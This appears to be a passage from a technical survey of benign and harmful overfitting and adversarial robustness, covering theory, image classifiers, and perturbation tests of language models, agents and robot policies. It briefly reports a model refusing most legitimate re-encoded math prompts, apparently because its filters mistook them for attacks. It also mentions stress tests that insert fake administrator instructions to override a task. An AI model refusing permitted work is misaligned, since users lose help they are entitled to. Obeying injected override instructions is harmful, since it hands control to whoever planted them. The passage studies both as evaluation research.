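In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, the correct function was x³ − x for inputs between −2 and 2, and each method learned from 80 points whose labels had a noise variance of 0.5. The table gives the median loss over 100 repetitions.

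| Method | Fit to the labels | Loss, no shift | Loss, shifts up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth local curve | Not forced | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, moved at the training points | Within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same curve, moved at the training points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local curve that passes through every label | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Copy of the nearest label | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
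| Neural network with the smallest weights that fit | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Some increase in loss is unavoidable because x³ − x is steep near the ends of the range. Even the correct function would have a loss of about 0.06 with these shifts, so the smooth curve's rise to 0.158 is partly due to the task. The local curve that passes through every label is the clearest example of benign overfitting. It is only slightly worse than the smooth curve without shifts, but more than five times worse with them. The neural network predicts badly even without shifts, so its overfitting is not benign. Its results also varied so much between repetitions that the exact figures mean little.

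More data can make an interpolating model worse, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In another simulation, with shifts of up to 0.1, they increased the number of training points from 80 to 300. The smooth curve's loss fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the interpolating curve's loss rose from 1.233 to 2.246. On average, about four training points lie within 0.1 of each input when there are 80 points, and about 15 when there are 300. The largest of 15 label errors is usually bigger than the largest of four.

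A similar pattern appeared in a network that predicts a car's fuel economy from its weight and horsepower, trained on 300 cars and tested on 92. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the error on unaltered test cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. When the inputs were shifted by up to a tenth of their range, the error rose from 1.313 to 3.042. Part of the error at epoch 30 is expected, because changing a car's weight by a tenth of the range should change the prediction. But the correct answers stayed the same throughout training, so they can't explain why the error then more than doubled. The increase was smaller when the network used all the available predictors.

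### Brittleness without label noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that an exact fit can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. They study linear models with more input features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The usual training method finds the set with the smallest weights.

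In a small example, a linear model should output x₁ and ignore a second input, x₂. Its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and the correct label, 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are 0.5 for each input, so the model relies on x₂ as much as on x₁. Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, shrinks both. The errors below assume that new values of x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, and that an attacker can move x₂ by up to 0.4.

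| | Exact fit | With a ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Average squared error, no attack | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Average squared error under attack | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The penalty makes the model slightly worse at using x₁ and less dependent on x₂. On unaltered inputs, the two effects nearly cancel out. Under attack, reliance on x₂ does more harm, so the penalised model performs better. Donhauser and colleagues show that the same thing happens in models with thousands of inputs. They also trained small neural networks to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart, using images with doubtful cases removed, and found that stopping training early improved robustness.

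This is still overfitting in the sense used here, because the model has learned that x₁ and x₂ agree, which was an accident of the training data. But no two neighbouring points had conflicting labels, so the steepness argument doesn't apply, and checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

Prach and Lampert describe a case with neither noise nor overfitting. Each input has many large coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of the large coordinates, and the sign of the tiny coordinate always matches the label. A model that uses only the tiny coordinate classifies every new case correctly, but a tiny change to the input can flip its prediction. A robust model exists, but learning it requires seeing nearly every combination of the large coordinates. For a training set of a million examples, the construction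 uses 26 large coordinates, which have about 67 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, and no learning method can average 51% accuracy under attack.

CIFAR-10 seems to be partly like this. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variation was left, yet an ordinary network trained on what remained classified about 85% of test images correctly. The network must have used patterns too faint for a robust model to rely on.

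### How close together training examples are

The premise that inputs lie close together is hardest to defend for images, because each image consists of so many values (3,072 in CIFAR-10). Suppose n = 1,000,000 training points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where d is the number of values per input, and an attacker can move an input by up to r = 0.1. Then nr^d is 10,000 when d = 2 and 1 when d = 6. When d = 100, it is 10⁻⁹⁴, and the extra term in Peng and Yang's formula practically vanishes.

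Paleka and Sanyal (2022) reach the same limit by a different argument in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. They prove that, with enough examples, label noise makes any interpolating classifier vulnerable, even if the data doesn't form neat clusters. They estimate that MNIST would require around 10⁷⁸⁴ examples. They also show that the need for so many examples is not just a weakness of their proof. Points scattered over a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that a classifier can fit wrong labels at a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension and still be robust almost everywhere.

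A common reply is that real images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and photographs vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose, lighting and shape. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. This helps less than one might expect, because nr^d reaches 1 only when r is about 0.33 for MNIST (60,000 images, 10 dimensions) and about 0.66 for ImageNet (14 million images, 40 dimensions). Distances within the set of realistic images aren't directly comparable with changes in pixel values, but these are large moves across the data, while attacks on images are usually faint.

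Paleka and Sanyal tested the reply against experiments on CIFAR-10. Label noise does much more damage in real networks than the distances between images can explain. A network trained with 70% label noise had an adversarial error of 80% when each pixel value could change by 0.001. With 10% label noise, reaching the same error took changes of 0.004. If nearness to wrong labels were the whole explanation, making the changes four times as large would compensate for having a seventh of the noise, so 4^k would equal 7, where k is the number of dimensions. That gives k ≈ 1.4, which is far too low for photographs.

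Paleka and Sanyal suggest that when a network fits a wrong label, it may extend that label over a wide region, in directions in which the training images hardly vary. In principle, it could confine the label to a tiny region around the training image. Ordinary test images would not enter the wider region, but an attacker could push many of them into it with a small unnatural change. Paleka and Sanyal construct a two-dimensional example to illustrate how this might happen, but they have only limited evidence that real networks behave this way.

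### Whether a large model has to be steep

If training points are far apart, a smooth function can fit any labels. One way to build it is to place a gentle bump around each point, with a height equal to the label. For n points in d dimensions, a model needs about n × d parameters to store the positions and heights of these bumps, whereas fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about n.

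Bubeck and Sellke prove that this higher price is unavoidable for a broad class of data. Their law of robustness states that a model with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

√(nd/p).

The proof uses a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L gives nearly the same output for most inputs. The probability that such a function, chosen in advance, matches random labels at all n points is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

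For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, a model with 60,000 parameters could fit the labels but would need a Lipschitz constant on the order of 28. With 47 million parameters, the lower limit falls to the order of 1. A large model therefore doesn't have to be brittle, but training may find a steep solution even where a smooth one exists. Adding parameters also stops helping once the data are dense enough. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that for general data, the Lipschitz constant of a function that fits n examples with d inputs exactly may have to grow like n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. With a million examples, n^(1/d) is 1,000 for two inputs but only about 1.15 for 100.

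A lack of parameters can make a model steep even when no two training examples are close, as linear models show. Suppose a linear model is fitted to 1,000 examples with 100,000 inputs each, where each input varies with a standard deviation of 0.001 and the labels have a noise of 0.5. The smallest weights that fit the noise have a combined length of 50. On a new example they add a typical error of 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, so the overfitting looks benign. But an attacker who changes the inputs by a total length of 0.01 in the direction of those weights moves the output by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Separate bumps around the examples could fit the same noise with typical slopes of about 2, but a linear model has only one parameter per input and can't form them. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that adversarial risk can become very large in this way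 even when the correct function is robust.

The effect of overfitting depends on the noise and the training method. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an earlier proof that linear classifiers trained on attacked examples can overfit and still come close to the best possible accuracy under moderate attacks.

A network can fit its training images closely without having steep slopes. The most direct evidence comes from networks with a built-in limit on steepness. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1 on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs. The networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, with enough margin to tolerate small changes, but did much worse on test images. They failed because the correct class often led the others by too little on new images, or didn't lead at all, and not because of steep slopes,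 which the limit rules out. Doubling the training data raised their certified accuracy on test images by about 5 percentage points. This is the opposite of the curse of sample size, which applies to models that copy noisy labels at points within an attacker's reach.

Bubeck and Sellke also apply their law to real networks, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks in 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion. The estimate depends on guesses about the dimension of the data and the amount of noise. The law also concerns the point where a network's output changes fastest, whereas robustness tests measure how often attacks succeed on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) has since linked the two mathematically, but its lower bounds don't predict the robust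 accuracy of a particular network.

### Label noise in real networks

Experiments can test the effect of label noise without assuming anything about dimensions. Sanyal and colleagues took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to the pixels, and swapped the labels on a chosen share of them. They then tried to train a small network until it reproduced every label. When the pixel noise was very weak, the images of each digit were almost identical, so the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels and remained robust. When the pixel noise was strong, the images differed enough for the network to memorise the wrong labels. Over a range of label noise, its error on unaltered test images stayed close to zero, but its error under attack jumped.

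In the network's internal representation, most altered images from successful attacks also lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class, as expected from the steepness argument. Early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the wrong labels, far fewer attacks succeeded. Stopping training early therefore limits both memorisation and vulnerability to attack.

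Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment on all of MNIST, and again the error under attack rose much faster with label noise than the ordinary error. In another test, they gave random labels to 15% of the images, or about 9,000. An ordinary network reproduced all the training labels, while an adversarially trained network failed to reproduce 997, of which 994 were random. Adversarial training therefore resists noise only partly, since the network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

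Resisting memorisation can reduce accuracy. A learning procedure can't easily distinguish a rare but correctly labelled example, such as an unusual breed of cat, from a labelling mistake. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to misclassify such training images and similar test images, while ordinary networks memorise the training images and classify the similar test images correctly. As the strength of the attacks used in training increased, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell from 95.25% to 81.62%.

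Randomly swapped labels also harm robustness more than human labelling mistakes do. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR-10 exactly, using labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, while the same share of random errors clearly reduced robustness. Human mistakes tend to fall on atypical images, so a memorised mistake has few ordinary images nearby. This may not hold for pedestrian detectors, because the small and half-hidden people that annotators overlook are common.

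Sanyal and colleagues stress that correcting the labels is not enough to make a network robust. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard was trained on the standard labels, which contain few errors, yet its accuracy under attack is 0.0%. Label noise can make a network more brittle, but most of the brittleness of ordinary image networks must have other causes.

### Robust overfitting

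Adversarial training has its own form of overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, they found that after a certain point, further training makes a network better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting them on test images. The table shows the share of test images that networks got wrong under attack.

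| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the test images to choose when to stop training. Even so, stopping then made the standard 2018 method as good as the more elaborate methods published since. Penalties on large weights and other common remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping, and larger networks overfitted too.

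This is good evidence that overfitting can reduce robustness in real image networks, but it doesn't show that overfitting made ordinary networks brittle. On CIFAR-10, the overfitted network still resists attacks on almost half of the test images, while the ordinary network on RobustBench resists attacks on almost none.

Catastrophic overfitting has a similar name but is more sudden and has a different cause. It occurs when developers save time by training against a weak, single-step attack. In an experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under a stronger attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, although the network still resisted the attack used in training. The network had adapted to one kind of attack, and the failure did not appear in the training records.

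Later work has traced robust overfitting to particular training images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of several designs, using six methods, and checked each network at its most robust point. All 60 networks of a small design misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images when those images were attacked. For the largest design, the number was 1,559. Most of these images can't simply be mislabelled, since larger networks learned to classify many of them robustly.

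Lee and Chung argue that when a network can't learn the robust pattern in a difficult image, it memorises noise in the image instead, which eventually makes it less robust on other images. They prove this for a simplified two-layer network, and their experiments with real networks support it. In these experiments, a network trained on the outputs of an already robust "teacher" network overfitted less if the teacher was uncertain about the difficult images, because training then pushed it less strongly to fit them. A more robust teacher that was confident about those images could lead to a worse result.

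## What altered prompts, problems and scenes reveal about current models

Most of the proofs and experiments on overfitting concern simple curves and image classifiers. Language models are harder to study this way. The steepness argument depends on distances between inputs, so it doesn't carry over directly to text, and few outsiders can inspect a leading model's training data. Researchers therefore alter the input and measure how the score changes.

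Testers alter published problems in two ways to find opposite faults. Suppose a problem asks what Ana pays for 3 pens at 4 euros each. A tester can reword it and leave the answer at 12. If the model now gives another number, it is too sensitive to wording. Or the tester can change 3 pens to 5, so that the answer becomes 20. A model that has memorised the published problem may still answer 12 because it isn't sensitive enough to the changed number.

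A lower score after either kind of change can have causes other than overfitting. The altered problem may be harder, or the paraphrase may have changed the question by mistake. Some models give different answers from run to run even when the prompt stays the same, and some scoring programs reject correct answers that are in an unexpected format.

### Agents with reworded instructions and faulty tools

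In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

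Each agent did the tasks under normal conditions and then under three kinds of change, none of which should alter the correct result.

| Change | How the researchers made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a real user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments | Large differences between models |
| Tool faults | Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error | Most models near the ceiling |
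| Data formats | Tools returned "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", or "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" | Most models near the ceiling |

The score for each change is

R = min(accuracy under the change ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, 1),

which is a retention ratio capped at 1. The cap creates a small bias. If a change has no real effect, and chance makes the measured ratio 1.05 half the time and 0.95 the other half, the capped scores average 0.975. The overall robustness score is the mean of the three ratios, so a model that scores 1.0 on faults, 1.0 on formats and only 0.7 on rewording still gets 0.9.

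The high scores for tool faults may be due as much to the test as to the agents. In the published pseudocode, the software around the tools retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If a retry succeeds, the agent notices at most a short delay. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.105) end in a fault that the agent has to handle. A task with 20 calls would contain at least one such fault about a third of the time.

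The format test was also fairly mild. On τ-bench, the agent's tool descriptions already contained the new names, so it didn't have to guess them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice and left out reorganised databases and new versions of a tool's interface.

Models differed much more in how well they handled rewording, and the newest ones were generally only modestly better. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less damage on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense for any request. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and drift further from the answer at every step.

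Scoring could also contribute to this difference. τ-bench checks the final state of the database, while GAIA compares the agent's answer with the correct text after light clean-up. If a casual paraphrase omits the required answer format, an agent could find the right fact and still fail. The paraphrases are another weak point. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the filtering they describe removes only stray formatting and very short texts. One sample rewording, from a stronger setting than the one behind the main results, changes a departure "after 11 AM" to "after 11".

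The researchers also measured run-to-run variation by running every unaltered task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the model allowed it. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Consistency was low for all the models. Some of the apparent effect of rewording could therefore be noise, especially on τ-bench, where a single task accounts for almost 4 percentage points.

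Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and for each benchmark they used only one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools). Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Switching off randomness may also make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy.

Tests of agent safety provide even less evidence on this point. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and found that robustness "remains effectively unbenchmarked", with none treating it as the main subject. Several do test whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email, so the gap presumably concerns ordinary variation in wording, tools and surroundings. Results on one safety benchmark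 are also a poor guide to results on another. When the researchers ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks, agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Prompt sensitivity and the way testers score answers

Earlier studies reported very large effects of wording and layout. Golsefid (2026) cites one in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* in which changing only the format moved accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. For multiple-choice questions, testers often compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of reading its answer. A new template can shift those probabilities even if the answer the model would write stays the same. For open questions, a program may look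 for the answer in a fixed place or compare it with the expected answer word by word.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both by such rules and with a second language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 under the rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge instead of the rules also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

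On the MATH benchmark, a scoring program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. The problem therefore seems to be rigid scoring, and automatic scoring can work without a judge if the program accepts every correct form of the answer.

This argument is strong for averages and rankings but weaker for individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same every time, which the researchers count as further evidence of stability. On the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, this happened with 48% of the questions.

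A model's average score can stay steady even when its results on individual questions change. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the verdict changed on 14% of the sampled questions. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, where 140 are a coin toss under each template and the others never change, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6. That is 0.6 percentage points, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured. Someone comparing models can reasonably ignore such variation, but it matters to a person asking a single question about a medicine.

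Better scoring also doesn't help when a question has no correct answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reviews earlier work on survey-style questions about politics and values, where the order of the options, their labels and the question's phrasing strongly affected models' answers. It concludes that scores from such questions are hard to interpret as stable traits of a model.

Some later tests still find that small changes to a problem often flip a model's answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) used 677 grade-school mathematics problems and either replaced the characters' names or rewrote numbers, for instance "$5" as "5 dollars". Three open models had flip rates between 28.8% and 45.1%. These rates count only changes from right to wrong, so they can't be used to distinguish a general loss of ability from answers that change in both directions. Models also had to put the answer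 after a fixed marker, so if a rewording led a model to omit the marker, a correct answer could have been scored as an error.

Golsefid took more care over the paraphrases. She produced 4,473 altered versions of 100 grade-school problems, using automatic checks to reject those that changed the meaning. She then measured how much each accepted text differed from the original, instead of relying on the generator's intended severity. She defined a model's "collapse" as the first severity level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its own baseline. The stronger models among the four she tested coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and new layouts. All four collapsed when the text contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to override the task, supposedly from an administrator. Adding such instructions is hardly a small change, though, and the test accepted only the answer to the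 original problem.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses the most extreme re-encodings. The researchers transformed the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, such as reversing words, mixing two problems letter by letter, or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. They nearly always told the model how to undo the transformation. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. The researchers suspect that its safety filters mistook these prompts for attacks.

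Golikov and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that the reasoning of the open models is overfitted to standard text. A model has to decode the text before it can start on the mathematics, which makes the task longer, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Mixing up letters also destroys the tokens that a model normally reads. The direction of the text alone made a large difference: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on one year's problems when lines ran alternately left and right, but 65% when columns ran alternately down and up. Asking the models only to recover the original text would show how much of the loss comes from decoding.

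Reasoning before answering may help with milder rewording too, at least on hard problems. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on 100 difficult theorems, and changes in phrasing affected the two reasoning models least. On easier theorems, which the models got right at least 86% of the time, reasoning made no systematic difference.

### Mathematics problems with new answers

A rewording test can't catch a model that has memorised the correct answer, because that answer stays correct when the question is reworded. This matters when a benchmark is contaminated, meaning its test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. Those questions are no longer held out, so a high score on them may reflect memory.

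Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) popularized this kind of test in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, then tested 25 models on them. For 21 of the 25, the model's score on the original problems was on the high side of the range of its scores on the new versions. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

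They also found a gap of more than 12 points between the best and worst versions for one model and about 15 points for another, and took this as a sign of fragile reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) responded in *Towards more rigorous evaluations* by calling for basic statistics in such work. By a rough calculation, if a model solves each problem with a probability of 80%, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically be about 18 points apart. The true spread should be somewhat smaller, because some templates are always easy and others always hard, but gaps of 12 or 15 points aren't surprising.

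The fact that 21 of 25 models did better on the original problems is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 took the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain slightly easier numbers than the new versions, every model would have done better on them.

In the most famous result from *GSM-Symbolic*, accuracy fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. The clause didn't change the correct answer, so the test measures distraction and can't expose a memorised answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still commonly cite the paper, although the newest models it tested date from 2024.

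Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed a more informative test in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in two ways. A simple change, usually to the numbers, allows the original solution method to still work. A hard change alters just as little of the text but makes that method fail. Both changes give the problem a new answer. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's public training set and 115 from its test set. The table shows six of the 18 models.

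| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change | Effect of simple change, training problems | Effect of simple change, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% | −1 point | +3 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% | −5 | +3 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% | −8 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 58% | 39% | −5 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% | −10 | +2 |
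| MetaMath 13B | 21% | 8% | 6% | −25 | +3 |

MetaMath is a clear case of overfitting, because most of its apparent skill on the training problems was memory. It solved 53 of the 164 original training problems but only 12 after simple changes. If the changes had made the problems harder, its score on the 115 test problems should also have fallen, but it rose from 6 to 9 (although it had little room to fall).

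The evidence is less clear for the other models. Llama shows the same pattern more weakly. GPT-4o lost eight points on the training problems, but that amounts to 13 problems and could partly be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about as much on the test problems as on the training problems, so the comparison doesn't suggest that it had memorised the training set in particular. It could still have seen both sets, since both are public.

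Much of the drop after hard changes occurs because the annotators deliberately made those problems harder. To look for signs of memorisation, Huang and colleagues read through the errors. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third, which makes the correct answer 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. The researchers attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation, but these are rough estimates because they inspected only 20 errors.

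Researchers have since looked for changes that make a memorised solution fail. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the numbers in a problem and supplies the original answer instead. Ana's problem would become "Ana pays 12 euros for pens at 4 euros each. How many does she buy?" The arithmetic is no harder than before, but a model that has only memorised the original would probably repeat 12.

Other 2026 tests make the problem harder to recognise. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) used classic computer science problems, some with a known fast solution (the class P) and some without (the NP-complete problems). Several AI agents repeatedly rewrote each one to make it more difficult for models. Across twelve models, mean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the P problems and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete ones. On one pair of easy problems, about finding connected or unconnected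 groups in a network, accuracy began at 99% and fell by 52 points. The paper attributes this to the loss of textbook phrasing. This is plausible because the models did best at the start on problems with a standard wording and lost most when it disappeared. But the rewriting was designed to find versions that models would fail, so the drop is closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary rewording. The rewritten problems could also be harder for anyone because they are longer and more roundabout.

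Recent frontier models still score lower on some individual problems after small changes to the text. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on one competition problem after it was rephrased, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another after typos were added. These are selected examples, and the round percentages would fit ten attempts per version, in which case luck could produce some of the drops. If a model's true success rate is 80% with both wordings, it has about a 1 in 80 chance of getting ten out of ten on the first and six or fewer on the second. A test of several hundred combinations of model, problem and rewording should therefore turn up a few such cases by chance.

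The scoring rule of a related competition has the same difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses problems that a model solved every time and measures the largest drop in its success rate across seven kinds of alteration. A drop of 25 points or more is labelled "spurious", and a drop of 10 points or less is labelled "robust". Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% on every version, and it happened to solve the original every time. With ten attempts at each of the seven altered versions, it would still have about a 40% chance of being labelled "spurious". More attempts per version would reduce that risk.

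The newest models with published averages hold up fairly well. The simple changes in MATH-Perturb left o1-mini's score intact as early as 2025, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little under most of the re-encodings of AIME problems. The remaining weaknesses seem to be in particular problems, unfamiliar presentations and changes that require a new method. However, those averages can't rule out contamination. Golikov and colleagues kept the original answers, so a model that decoded the text could have reproduced a memorised answer to a competition problem from 2024.

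### Robots in altered scenes

Similar tests exist for robot control. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Researchers often train and test these models in LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of ten tasks each. By 2025, many models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that these scores largely reflect "rote memorization" of fixed links between scenes and movements. Its test changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the protocol as 20 attempts at each of the ten tasks in a suite, or 200 for every combination of suite and change. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way.

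The four changes test different things. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the correct movement, but moving the bowl does, so a memorised movement will miss. An arm that reaches for the bowl's old position has probably memorised the movement, while one that reaches towards the new position but closes its gripper too early has some other problem.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers seven kinds of change: camera position, the robot's starting pose, wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. The table gives the success rates of three models from 2026, which illustrate how uneven the results are. The models are MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*; w²VLA, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*; and ΔWAM, from the paper of the same name.

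| Model | Camera moved | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCF-Proto (May) | 69.7% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| w²VLA (June) | 9.8% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| ΔWAM (October) | 60.9% | 86.8% | 94.1% |

w²VLA succeeds in 88.6% of attempts when nothing is changed, so new lighting and backgrounds barely affect it, while a new camera position makes it nearly useless. The third model is also weak on layout, at 58.4%, yet its overall score of 87.8% is the best in its comparison. That score pools all the attempts, and some kinds of change must contribute far more attempts than others, because a plain average of the model's seven category scores couldn't be higher than 84% even if it never failed on noisy images.

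*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) adds three levels of severity. These are some of its success rates for GR00T-N1.7, in a version trained for LIBERO.

| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 63% | 46% | 29% |
| Errors in the reported position of the robot's hand | 59.5% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Typos in the instruction | 61% | 56% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 61.5% | 62% | 61% |
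| Extra objects in the scene | 72% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

The constant score for paraphrases could mean that the robot is robust to rewording or that it ignores its instructions. The typo results help to rule out the second explanation, since severe typos lower the success rate by almost 20 points and so the text must affect what the robot does. With extra objects, the robot did better in the supposedly severe version than in the mild one, and the difference is probably too large to be chance if each figure is based on 200 attempts. This suggests that the severity scale doesn't measure difficulty for this model.

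Whether the camera results show overfitting depends partly on what we expect a model to learn from its training data. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes the camera test as a check for overfitting to a fixed camera pose. But a model trained with one camera position could fail in new conditions without overfitting, just as a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime images could fail at night. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* points to the way models represent movement. When the viewpoint or the robot's starting pose changes, the same intended movement can require quite different numbers in a coordinate system fixed to the room. MCF-Proto instead expresses movements relative to what the camera currently shows, and its largest gains over other models came on these two changes.

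A useful experiment would train two copies of a model on the same number of demonstrations, one with a single camera position and the other with many. If the second copy performs well from a new position, the narrow range of the training data was the main cause of the failures. If the failures came instead from fitting the demonstrations too closely, training the first copy for less time should reduce them.

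### Controls that separate the explanations

For each rival explanation of a drop, there is a fairly cheap check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
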